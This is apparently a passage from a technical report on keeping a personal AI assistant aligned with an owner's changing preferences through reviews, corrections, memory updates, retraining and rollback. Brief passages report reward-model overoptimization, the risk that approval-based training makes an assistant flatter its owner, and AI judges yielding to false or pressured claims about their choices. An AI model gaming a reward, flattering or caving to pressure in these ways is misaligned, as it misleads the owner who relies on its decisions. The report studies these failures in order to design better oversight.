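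The evidence for the Digital Apprentice is thin. Weber and Taneja, who both work for the company Pheo, ran a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition and had a language model score the answers. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system had turned an expert's material into guidance on method and style. It fell to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic, and a different way of combining candidate answers restored it to 0.957. Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals or significance tests. The model that scored the answers also ranked the candidates, so part of the gain may reflect only which answers that model rates highly. Most importantly, the pilot didn't test promotion or demotion, so it doesn't show whether the levels make an agent safer.

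Software teams may be less strict in practice. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a team that relaxes its rules for routine updates after a quarter without incident. By the rule of three, 30 updates without an incident are still compatible with an error rate of almost 10 per cent.

### Reviews outside the calendar

Some events make drift so likely that the owner shouldn't wait for the next scheduled review. The interval formula gives a rough test of when an extra review is worth running. With a review every 20 days, drift that starts with an event runs for ten days on average and costs £200. An extra review costs £40, so it is worth running if the event has more than a 20 per cent chance of causing drift. The chance that drift begins during an ordinary 20-day interval is also 20 per cent.

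A new model version is the clearest case. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for monitoring coding agents, automatically lowers an agent's autonomy if a model upgrade makes it do worse on replayed tests or in actual use. For the small-firm assistant, the software should replay the reference set before the new model takes over. The owner can then review the new model's first 50 decisions, which take less than a day to collect. A review on the day of the upgrade would show her only the old model's work.

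The assistant has no record with a new tool. If it gains access to the firm's bank account, its clean record with train tickets is no evidence of how it will handle payments, so it should start again with approval of every action.

Life events are closer to the borderline, since just under 20 per cent of those in the HorizonBench survey came with a large change in preferences. The assistant only needs to recognise that something has happened, such as a new business partner, a move or a birth, without working out what has changed. It may find signs of the event in the owner's mail. She should also be able to start a review herself, because she may know about the change weeks before it appears in any message.

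More changes may follow such an event. *Inspection Policies* gives an approximate rule for a risk that varies over time, which is to make the frequency of checks proportional to the square root of the risk. If drift is four times as likely in the two months after the owner takes on a partner, she should review twice as often during those months, every 10 days instead of every 20.

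## How should the principal be asked for corrections?

Even when a review catches a wrong decision in time, the assistant can draw the wrong lesson from it. Suppose it reorders toner for the office printer, buying one unbranded cartridge for £18 from an online marketplace, with delivery in eight days. The owner rejects the purchase. She may want the printer maker's own cartridges, faster delivery, a seller she knows, or two cartridges at a time. The kind of answer she gives determines how many of these explanations the assistant can rule out.

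### What each kind of answer leaves open

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The probability that a person picks option c is

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / the sum of exp(β · r(c′)) over all the options c′

where r(c) is the value to the person of the behaviour that c stands for, and β again measures how consistently people pick the better option. With two options, this is the formula for comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Other kinds of feedback have other options. When the owner compares two cartridges, both are on the screen. When she rewrites an order, the options are all the orders she could have written, and the software has to guess what they were. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the system learn the wrong thing.

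| Form of answer | The owner's answer | What the assistant learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | "Wrong" | She expected something better | Brand, speed, seller and quantity |
| Choice between two | She prefers the maker's cartridge at £45, all else equal | The brand is worth at least £27 more to her | Whether speed, seller or quantity matter too |
| Edit | Two of the maker's cartridges from her usual supplier, delivered next day | One order that is right | Which of the four changes she cares about |
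| Rule | "Buy toner from our usual supplier" | The seller, for toner | What to do if the supplier has none, and whether the rule covers paper |
| Reason | "We ran out while printing a contract" | Running out is costly | Whether to pay for speed, order earlier or keep a spare |

A bare rejection leaves the four explanations as likely as before, at 25 per cent each if they started out equal. A comparison can do much better. Say the owner would pick the £45 cartridge 90 per cent of the time if her objection was to the brand, and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. If she picks it, the probability that the brand was the problem becomes

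0.25 × 0.9 / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 75%

If she picks the cheap one, it falls below 4 per cent. The two orders should differ in only one respect, though. If the £45 cartridge also came from her usual supplier, her choice would not show whether she was choosing the brand or the seller.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave less ambiguity about what a person wants than corrections do, because a comparison can rank any two behaviours, while a correction only compares two that start from the same situation. But the proof covers what all possible comparisons could reveal together, and the owner will answer only one or two. In an example by Jeon and colleagues, a robot crossing a room with a rug learned more from one demonstration of the right path than from one comparison. If the owner will answer only once, she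 should probably rewrite the order, which also gets her the toner.

Rules have a different problem, which is that people can't easily foresee what else a rule will affect. Instructors who helped develop *ValiAssist* (2026), a tool for checking AI-written feedback on students' programs, hesitated to apply a criterion widely because they couldn't tell whether it would work beyond the case in front of them. The tool therefore shows where each criterion matches and lets instructors add examples and counterexamples. Similarly, the software could show the owner which past orders the rule "never buy unbranded supplies" would have changed. If 14 of them were for printer paper, she could limit the rule to toner.

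People often don't know the reasons for their own choices, though reasons seem the most informative kind of answer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position, and they gave reasons based on differences that did not exist. Asking for a reason can also change the answer. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about which patient should get a donated kidney. Two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants mattered when the interviewer asked them why. Their second opinion may have been better, but a system that had stored only their first would be wrong about their current view.

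### Showing choices or writing instructions

The assistant could also skip the explanations and learn from what the owner picks. Economists call preferences that people put into words "stated" and those inferred from choices "revealed". *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tests which kind guides an AI agent better.

The study's 267 participants each made 13 choices between two lotteries with known odds and prizes. They then spent at least a minute, with those choices in view, writing instructions for an agent that would choose for them in similar lotteries. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 used the earlier choices to predict what each participant would pick in 13 new pairs of lotteries, and another copy used the instructions. Participants' bonuses could depend on their own decisions or on the agents', so they had a reason to choose sincerely and write clearly.

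| What the agent knew about the participant | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Choices had a statistically clear but small advantage over written instructions. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory. The instructions did worse mainly because of how participants wrote them. Participants wrote 239 characters on average and Claude wrote 1,546, and Claude's version did about as well as the choices. An assistant could therefore draft a rule from the owner's past choices and let her check it. But this depends on the model, because instructions written by GPT-5.4 were no better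 than the participants' own.

Results varied widely between participants. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of them and instructions for 28 per cent, with a tie for the rest. Participants also had to decide which of the two agents should act for them. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56 per cent picked the better agent, which is not reliably better than chance. The owner may be no better at judging how the assistant should learn from her.

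These lotteries differed in a few numbers, and the new pairs closely resembled the old ones. The session lasted 27 minutes on average, so tastes had little time to change. Over a year, past choices go out of date. All the cheap train tickets the owner approved before February are now evidence of a preference she no longer has, and one written sentence can correct this if the model gives it enough weight. When an agent had both past choices and written instructions, and the two led to different predictions, it followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time if it ran on Claude and 49 per cent if it ran on GPT-5.4. The owner should therefore state that her newest written rule overrides older choices.

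### Standards that form during the review

Both methods assume that the owner knows what she wants when the review begins. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners judge the output of a language model that picked out names from 100 tweets. The practitioners gave each output a thumbs up or down and listed the criteria a good output should meet. They needed criteria to judge the outputs, but had to judge outputs to find out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting change in standards "criteria drift".

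Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two people began by rejecting any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to accept an output if most of its items were proper nouns. An output they rejected early could have passed later, although neither the task nor the model had changed. One participant twice rejected an output that seemed fine, just to be consistent with earlier verdicts.

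A study of nine people in single sessions can show that criteria drift happens, but not how common it is. In a later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts and lay users also refined and added criteria after seeing outputs, while some of their earlier concerns became less prominent. It raises the question of whether people had really changed their standards or were just reacting to the outputs they happened to see. Larger direct tests seem scarce, since *RubricCraft* (2026) still names the work by Shankar and colleagues as its closest precedent.

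If the owner's standards have become clearer, her later verdicts should replace the earlier ones in the reference set. If she has merely seen ten sloppy letters in a row and now finds an average one acceptable, the earlier verdicts may be better. She can reduce this effect by looking through about 20 decisions before she judges any, as one of the nine practitioners recommended, and by judging the first few again at the end. The software should also store each verdict with the rule she was applying, so that she can find the affected verdicts when she revises a rule.

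### When the owner disagrees with herself

People also answer the same question differently even without new examples to learn from. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two fictional patients should get a kidney. In the main study, 52 participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. To make the repeats hard to recognise, the software swapped the patients' left and right positions and reordered their details.

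Participants gave their own usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on three pairs of patients where nearly everyone agreed, but only 86 to 88 per cent of the time on three controversial pairs. All but five of the 52 participants changed an answer at least once. They took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. Answers changed most when a participant valued the two patients about equally.

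Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the study with 404 people over three to five sessions and found that answers to the same pair changed 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. AI models trained on the least consistent people had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher when predicting their answers. The more consistent half of participants relied on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or have worked out what mattered to them, and Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone cannot show which.

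Most of the owner's verdicts should be more stable than verdicts on who gets a kidney, because choosing toner is much easier. She can measure this by having the software mix five old cases into each monthly review of 50. It should list the details in a new order and leave out her earlier verdict and anything that has happened since, such as a leaking cartridge. If 51 of the 60 pairs of verdicts agree after a year, her self-agreement is 85 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 74 to 92. Some cases should also be repeated within a single review. If she agrees with herself 95 per cent of the time within an hour but only 75 per cent after three months, part of the difference may be a real change in her wishes.

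Self-agreement limits what her disagreement with the assistant can prove. Let e be the probability that a single verdict departs from her settled view, and assume that these departures are independent and equally likely for every decision. Two verdicts on the same case agree if both follow her settled view or both depart from it:

self-agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

With self-agreement of 85 per cent, e is 8.2 per cent. An assistant that followed her settled view perfectly would still have about four of its 50 reviewed decisions rejected, and would agree with her verdicts only 92 per cent of the time. If the assistant gets a share q of its decisions wrong, the share she rejects is

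rejected = e + q(1 − 2e)

If 2 per cent of the assistant's decisions are wrong, the principal rejects 9.8 per cent, or about five out of 50. Only one of those five is a real mistake, so if the assistant rewrote its notes after every rejection, four of the five changes would make the notes worse.

The kidney studies suggest that this calculation is too pessimistic, because verdicts on clear cases hardly vary. If ten of the 50 decisions are close calls and the rest are clear, the owner can expect about one false rejection a month, which still equals the number of real mistakes in the sample at an error rate of 2 per cent. The easiest remedy is to show her a rejected close call again a week or two later, before her rejection changes any rule. Even in the pessimistic case, a decision she rejects twice has a 72 per cent chance of being a real mistake, compared with 19 per cent after one rejection.

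In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) excluded the least consistent annotators from data on which AI outputs are harmful, and the majority verdict flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They argue that many answers in such data reflect no real preference, since people will answer a question even if they have no opinion. The owner can't be excluded from reviewing her own system, but the review screen can offer her a third button, "I don't mind", for choices where she has no preference, such as between two brands of envelope.

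### Defending a choice one never made

People may not notice when software records the opposite of what they chose, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. Wu describes the original experiment, by Johansson and colleagues (2005), in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces and the experimenters secretly swapped the pictures before asking them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed reasons for choices they had not made.

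Wu repeated this with the kind of work that produces training data for language models. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI replies. After four of the 20 choices, they were shown the rejected reply under a heading that identified it as their selection, and were asked to justify it. Participants reported 9 per cent of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a reply explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other reply, which calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

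Swaps were easy to miss because the texts were unfamiliar, the choice had no consequences, and the page did not show the two replies side by side. Forty per cent of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, even though most of them let swaps pass. The owner would probably notice if the software claimed that she had approved a contract she had refused, but she might not notice if it misreported which of two polite replies to a supplier she had chosen.

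Replacing her with an AI judge does not reliably solve this. Wu falsely told fifteen language models that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false claim in 4 to 33 per cent of cases. When Wu correctly named a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the models gave in far more often, at a median rate of 91 per cent.

Wrong records do the most damage when the options are close, which is also when people are least consistent. Wu trained reward models on data in which 30 per cent of the preferences were reversed. The smaller of two models changed its preference on 40 per cent of test pairs when the reversed pairs were the closest ones, compared with 23 per cent when they were the clearest. The software should therefore store the exact options the owner saw along with her answer, and any summary such as "you prefer informal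 replies" should link to those records.

### Edits, complaints and silence

The owner also gives feedback outside reviews, for example when she rewrites a letter before it goes out. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) built a writing assistant that learns from such edits. After each substantial edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that best explains it, such as "informal, no closing". For a new letter, the software finds the most similar earlier tasks, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the model's instructions. Its drafts needed less editing than those from the methods they compared it with. The user can also read and change the descriptions.

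Gao and colleagues acknowledge that one edit can have several interpretations. An owner who deletes a paragraph from a letter to a client may want shorter letters, or she may be removing an outdated price. Their assistant also treats little or no editing as confirmation that it guessed the preference correctly. That was reasonable in their test, where GPT-4 played the user and checked every text against a fixed preference. But a human owner who is late for a meeting may send a letter she doesn't like without editing it.

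Complaints are easier to interpret, since people usually complain because something is wrong. In *DRIFT* (an acronym unrelated to the drift discussed in this report), Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of users give explicit feedback, such as a thumbs up. They looked for feedback in the conversations themselves, using 88,920 ChatGPT conversations that GPT-4 had labelled. About 12 per cent showed dissatisfaction, 5 per cent showed satisfaction and 83 per cent showed neither.

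Wang and colleagues had a model read a user's complaint and write a new reply, then trained it to prefer the new reply to the one that had caused the complaint. This raised the score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 48.7 to 51.1 on a test of difficult real requests. Training on a similar amount of data from replies people had liked lowered the score to 37.9, so complaints were the more useful signal in this comparison. However, the test measured the general quality of replies, not how well a model fits one person, and no user confirmed that the new replies were what they had wanted.

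Most of the small-firm assistant's decisions will get neither an edit nor a complaint, and it is tempting to count them as approved. In the scheme of Jeon and colleagues, doing nothing can be informative, because someone who lets a robot continue could have switched it off. But this holds only if the person was watching. Say 4 per cent of decisions are wrong and the owner complains about one wrong decision in ten, and never about a right one. If she says nothing, the probability that a decision was wrong is

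0.04 × 0.9 / (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96) = 3.6%

The principal's silence has lowered the chance that a decision was wrong by less than half a percentage point. If she complained about nine wrong decisions in ten, silence would lower it to 0.4 per cent. Her silence about decisions she never sees, such as ignored invitations, is not evidence that they were right or wrong. The log should therefore distinguish decisions she opened and left unchanged from those she never opened, and the software should add either kind to the reference set only after she gives an explicit verdict.

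### Asking for her choice first

Explicit verdicts are also biased if the screen opens with the assistant's purchase and asks whether it was all right. People's judgements tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. To avoid this, Ellis and Huang gave their participants no sample instructions. Wu recommends having people state their criteria before they commit to a choice. The following layout is a proposal based on these ideas, and nobody seems to have tested it on reviews of an AI assistant.

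1. The screen shows the situation as it was when the assistant acted. For the toner, that means the offers available, with their prices, sellers and delivery times, in random order and without marking the one the assistant bought.
2. The owner picks an offer, writes in another one, or clicks "I don't mind".
3. The software reveals the assistant's purchase and asks whether she would have rejected it.
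4. If she would have, the software lists the differences between the two orders and asks which of them mattered.

Step two has to let her write in another option, because an assistant that never considered her usual supplier will leave it off the list. Step three is necessary because a different choice is not always a mistake; she may have picked one brand of paper but be equally happy with the other. Step four gives the assistant both the right order and the reason for it, which an edit alone leaves unclear. A letter has no list of options, so before she sees what the assistant sent, she could write one line about what she would have replied.

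This takes longer than clicking "approve", so she may want to use it for only some of the 50 decisions. If the software picks those at random, she can also measure how much the usual layout influences her. Suppose she rejects 12 per cent of decisions when she chooses first, and 4 per cent when she sees the assistant's choice first. With 25 decisions in each group, this gap could easily be chance. After six months, with 150 in each group, the same gap would probably mean she had been accepting purchases she would not have made herself.

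## How does a correction change what the system does next?

Once the owner has asked for exchangeable tickets on client journeys, the effect of her correction depends on where the assistant keeps its preferences.

| Where the preference sits | When the correction takes effect | How far it reaches | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note in memory | At the next task for which the search finds the note | Tasks that look similar to the search and the model | Restore the old text, if the software kept it |
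| Written rule | At the next task | Every task the wording covers | Delete or reword the rule |
| Probability | After several verdicts | Every decision of that kind | Recalculate it from the logged verdicts |
| Reward model or trained weights | After the next round of training | Hard to predict, and possibly unrelated tasks | Reload an earlier version, which also removes the other corrections from that round |

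### Editing a note or a rule

In the agents that Liang and colleagues built, a language model first checks whether the feedback contains anything worth storing, so a "thank you" changes nothing. The agent then either merges the correction into a similar note, replacing the old text, or adds it as a new note.

If the software merges notes too readily, it might combine the ticket correction with a note about hotels and produce "prefers flexible bookings". If it merges them too rarely, the old note "book the cheapest fare" stays in memory next to the correction, and the next search may find either.

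A merged note also has to preserve when each preference applies. In an example by Liang and colleagues, a user called Kate names Coke as her favourite drink. The agent later brings her a Coke when she is sleepy, and she says she prefers tea when sleepy. The right update keeps Coke as her usual preference and adds tea as the exception for when she is sleepy. If the model had rewritten the note as "prefers tea", it could have brought her tea at times when she wanted Coke.

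A badly worded rule does more damage than a bad note, because it applies every time. "Always book exchangeable tickets" would also cover the owner's holidays. A new rule can also contradict an old one. Suppose she wrote last year that no train ticket may cost more than £60, and an exchangeable ticket to a client costs £85. The language model has to break one of them, and after an upgrade it may break the other. When the software shows her which past decisions a new rule would have changed, it could also list those where two rules conflict, so she can decide which takes priority. Automatically giving the newest rule priority is risky, because she may have forgotten the price limit but still want it.

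### How fast an average forgets

Software can also store a preference as a number, such as the probability that the owner will accept the cheapest fare. Suppose she has approved 40 such bookings and rejected 2. The plain share of approvals is 40/42, or 95 per cent. If she now changes her mind completely, then after r more rejections the share is

40 / (42 + r)

and it takes 39 rejections in a row to fall below one half. As with ExpeL's vote counts, a long good record outweighs recent failures.

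An exponential average gives old verdicts less and less weight:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest verdict

where an approval is 1 and a rejection is 0. Starting from 95 per cent, it falls below one half at the seventh rejection. The price is that a single stray verdict moves it further.

| Estimate | Rejections in a row to fall below one half | Value after one rejection | As noisy as a plain average of |
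|---|---|---|---|
| Plain share | 39 | 93% | all 43 verdicts |
| Average that keeps 0.95 | 13 | 90% | 39 verdicts |
| Average that keeps 0.9 | 7 | 86% | 19 verdicts |
| Average that keeps 0.8 | 3 | 76% | 9 verdicts |

The plain share gets steadier as verdicts accumulate, while the exponential average keeps fluctuating. Suppose the owner is happy with the cheapest fare on a random 70 per cent of journeys, and this rate doesn't change. An exponential average that keeps 0.9 of its previous value at each verdict will still be below one half about 3 to 4 per cent of the time, and the assistant will then buy more expensive tickets for no reason. After 100 verdicts, the plain share would almost never fall below one half.

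Even seven rejections can take a long time to collect. If the owner reviews one decision in 40, she sees seven wrong tickets only after about 280 bookings. A preference she can put into words should therefore also go into a note or rule.

Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, combine a fast average with a slow one:

estimate = λ × mean of the last W values + (1 − λ) × exponential average

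With λ at one half and W at 5, the ticket estimate would fall below one half after four rejections instead of seven. The software also divides the gap between the two averages by a measure of their combined variability, and it can rewrite the instructions to the language model when the result passes a threshold.

Sun and colleagues apply this to five features of style: tone, length, emotion, information density and formality. The software turns the estimates into words such as "humorous" or "brief" and adds them to the prompt, without retraining the model. They added the method to four existing memory systems and tested them on questions about long conversations. With a language model of 7 billion parameters, the best system's score on questions about time (the average of two measures of overlap with the right answer) rose from 16.1 to 22.4. A fixed style profile, averaged over the first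 five turns, reached 19.5, so about half of the gain did not come from tracking changes. The questions also tested memory for what people had said, not whether a reply suited a user whose tastes had changed.

The only direct test of a changed preference was one invented conversation of five turns. The user asks for something funny, then announces a serious task and requests more detail. Human raters scored the replies for fit, giving them 4.5 out of 5 with the method and 2.2 without it, but a detector is hardly necessary when the user states the change so plainly. The method also measures length and density from the assistant's own replies, so an assistant that writes too much could record a preference for long answers that its user doesn't have.

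### Retraining on dated comparisons

One common way to change the weights, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on pairs of replies in which a person preferred one to the other, without fitting a separate reward model first. It gives a comparison from last year the same weight as one from yesterday. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add a discount for age and call the result non-stationary DPO. Training tries to make this loss as small as possible:

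loss = − sum over all comparisons of γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected))

Here t is the time of the comparison, T is the present and γ is the discount, between 0 and 1. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. The score s of a reply is

s = τ × log(its probability under the new model / its probability under the original model)

where τ controls how strongly training holds the new model to the original. The loss falls when the model makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. If γ is 0.95, a comparison 20 steps older than the newest counts 36 per cent as much, and one 50 steps older counts 8 per cent.

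The more preferences may have moved, the faster the method should discount older data. For a simplified class of models, Son and colleagues prove a limit on the error when the discount factor γ is set to 1 − √(B/(dT)), where B is the largest total drift they allow, d is the number of features the model uses and T is the number of time steps. Under drift, halving this limit takes about 16 times as much data, compared with four times for standard methods when preferences stay the same.

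Son and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b on comparisons spread over 100 simulated time steps. In one experiment, the reward model supplying the preferences was replaced by a different one partway through. When the switch was recent and reversed most of the preferences, discounting older comparisons improved accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. When preferences changed gradually, the gain was over 10 points in one dataset, and when they didn't change at all, discounting did no harm. Adding the date to each prompt so that the model could learn the trend hardly helped. In a simpler simulation, discarding all data older than a fixed age eventually worked about as well as discounting, but it took more training and depended more on choosing the right age.

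These results apply poorly to a system with one owner. For one dataset, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a developer would not know. In another, discounting made no difference unless more than 70 per cent of the comparisons in question had reversed. When the owner changes her mind about client journeys, perhaps one in 100 of her past verdicts becomes wrong, and discounting all the old ones would also weaken the 99 that are still right. The experiments with reward models also used training sets of at least 10,000 comparisons, which would take her nearly 17 years to produce at 50 verdicts a month. She would do better to find the verdicts that her correction contradicts and relabel or delete them.

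*PEARL* (2026) addresses this problem of forgetting selectively when only some preferences have changed. In one of its simulations, three quarters of users changed quickly over the first three rounds and then settled. All methods got much worse at first, but by the tenth round PEARL was 3.6 points ahead of a method that always chose what currently looked best, because it had tried more alternatives during the change and so learned more about the new preferences. *PREFER* (2026), a system that learns what a user looks for in summaries of product reviews, showed a similar pattern. Two versions both adapted to a shift in preferences with a delay, but the one that selected its material partly at random recovered better, because the other was more likely to stick with its early choices. Similarly, an assistant that always buys the cheapest fare gets little evidence about what else its owner would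 accept. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) also adds time-dependent weights to DPO, but for the turns of a single conversation, so it doesn't address changes over months.

### When training goes too far

A learned reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to those it was fitted on. Suppose the owner's verdicts cover tickets between £40 and £90, and she usually preferred the more expensive, exchangeable ones. A reward model could learn that a higher price is better, which fits most of her verdicts. If the assistant is then trained to maximise the model's score, it may buy first-class tickets for £300.

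Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Because human judgements are expensive, a large reward model played the part of the human and labelled 100,000 comparisons. They fitted smaller reward models to these labels and then selected or trained a language model's replies to score well on the smaller models. The true reward, as judged by the large model, rose at first and then fell. When the language model wrote n replies and the software picked the one with the highest score, the true reward followed

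R = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the replies have moved from those of the original model (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Meanwhile, the score that the system is optimising can keep rising, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress.

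More data delayed the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times did not. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but in these experiments the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao, Schulman and Hilton caution that this finding may depend on their settings.

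Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning from the earlier study also described how replies improved and then declined under methods like DPO. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of data allows a model to move. In their theory, the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

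√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence from the original model. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further risks exploiting the reward model's errors. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable improvement by only about 40 per cent. The predicted curve fitted their experiments well over that range, and far better than a straight line. But a large reward model again stood in for people, and the experiments selected or reweighted the replies of a fixed model instead of training a new one.

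Fifty verdicts a month justify very little change to the model's weights, and the owner's personal corrections are safer kept as notes and rules. If the reward is only her approval, training can also make the assistant more likely to flatter her.

### Testing the update on old cases

Any of these updates can break something that used to work, so the software replays the reference set before the new version takes over. Suppose the set contains 200 cases, and six results have changed since the ticket correction. Four are client journeys that now get exchangeable tickets, as the owner intended. The fifth is her holiday, so the correction is too broad. The sixth is an order for a more expensive brand of printer paper, which has nothing to do with travel. She can narrow the correction's wording and run the test again.

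One replay of each case is not enough, because language models can give different answers to the same request. A mistake that occurs in one run out of five has an 80 per cent chance of not appearing in a single replay, but only an 11 per cent chance of not appearing in ten. If an update breaks 1 per cent of all decisions, 200 random cases have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A random set may still contain no examples of a rare kind of decision, so with each correction the owner could add a few cases from just inside and just outside the correction's scope, such as a client journey, a private journey and a hotel for a client visit.

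It also helps to store the answer the principal used to want, as HorizonBench does, and the date she expressed each preference. These records let Li and colleagues distinguish a model that failed to update a preference from one that never saw it or retrieved the wrong one. If the system still picks the cheapest ticket for a client journey in the reference set, the correction has probably not taken effect. If it picks an exchangeable ticket for the wrong day, the error has another cause.

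A reference set goes out of date as the owner's wishes change, suppliers close and prices rise. It also becomes less informative with use. If the owner rewords a rule until all 200 cases pass, the rule may fit those cases and little else, which is over-optimisation even though no training is involved. To guard against this, the software can keep a quarter of the cases hidden until the final test and regularly replace them with newly reviewed decisions.

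In three of four settings, Keswani and colleagues found that models trained on the answers of people with unstable preferences tended to get worse at predicting those people's later answers. A reference set of these people's old answers would hide this decline, because the model would still score well by matching them. When the owner makes a correction, the software should therefore list the stored cases that the correction contradicts and ask her about each one. It can also ask her to confirm any case more than a year old.

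### Undoing a correction

Versioning means saving a dated copy of the assistant's notes, rules, averages, settings and model version, which together determine how it behaves. Rollback means restoring one of these copies. If the owner finds on 10 April that the ticket correction was too broad, she wants to undo only that correction, but restoring the copy from 1 April would also remove the good corrections made since then.

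Undoing a mistaken correction to notes and rules is possible if the log contains the old text, the new text and the correction behind each edit. The merging step in the system by Liang and colleagues replaces the old text, so the software would need to save it separately. If a later correction has changed the same merged note, someone has to separate their effects by hand. An average is easier to repair, because the software can remove the mistaken verdict and recalculate from the log.

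A bad correction is hardest to undo once it has been trained into the model's weights. It changes many parameters that other corrections also change, so a developer can't simply subtract it. The reliable method is to restore the weights from before the faulty round and train again without the bad example. Some developers instead freeze the original weights and train a small additional set, called an adapter, which they can remove later. At Airbnb, Zhao and colleagues merged the adapter into the main weights for efficient deployment, so they would have to load a saved earlier version to go back.

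Rollback also has limits outside the software. Returning to an earlier language model is possible only while the vendor still offers it, and a rollback doesn't cancel tickets the assistant has already bought. After a rollback, the assistant should start a new session so that it doesn't copy its own recent decisions.

### A working loop at Airbnb

The most detailed account of a deployed loop of this kind is *Agent-in-the-Loop*, in which Zhao and colleagues describe the pilot with 40 customer-support workers at Airbnb. An AI system searched the company's guides, policies and past cases, and suggested replies to customers' messages. The workers gave four kinds of feedback on more than 5,000 cases:

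1. They compared two suggested replies and marked one as slightly better, better or significantly better.
2. They recorded whether they would use a suggestion, and why.
3. They rated whether the documents behind it were relevant.
4. They named any policy or other knowledge that the system had missed.

After human and AI reviewers had checked this feedback, an automated filter removed 14 per cent of the examples before Airbnb trained the search models and 35 per cent before it trained the model that writes replies. The retrained models had to run on a curated set of test cases before they went back into service. The new loop cut the time for an update from three months to weeks. Under the previous process, people labelled old cases in spreadsheets and a labelling tool.

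| Measure | Before retraining | Retrained on the old kind of labels | Retrained on live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found among the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 documents that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources that humans cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

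Live feedback gave the best result on every measure, but retraining on the old kind of labels achieved 41 to 70 per cent of the gain on each. The comparison may favour the live method because the test cases came from the same live feedback process as its training data. In direct comparisons, people preferred the retrained system's reply 60 per cent of the time and the earlier system's 33 per cent. Workers also used the retrained system's suggestions 4.5 per cent more often.

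Two of the pilot's findings concern side effects. When Zhao and colleagues trained only on replies that workers had marked as clearly better, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the overlap with human sources fell from 0.123 to 0.109. Also requiring that the worker had used the reply raised the overlap to 0.137 and left helpfulness at 0.718. The second finding concerns the loss of earlier learning. Training on a mix of old and new feedback, rather than new feedback alone, improved the ranking of documents by 8 per cent on old cases and by 4 per cent on recent ones. The case for discounting old data may still hold despite this result, because most of Airbnb's old feedback was probably still correct, whereas Son and colleagues saw the largest gains from discounting when most of the preferences had reversed.

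In about 2,000 cases, the pilot also compared feedback that workers gave during the conversation with feedback they gave after it ended. The delay made almost no difference for the first three kinds of feedback, but for missing knowledge, agreement with the reviewers fell from 76.5 to 63.9 per cent. The owner of the small firm can therefore probably wait until the monthly review to judge a reply, but should immediately write down any fact the assistant lacked.

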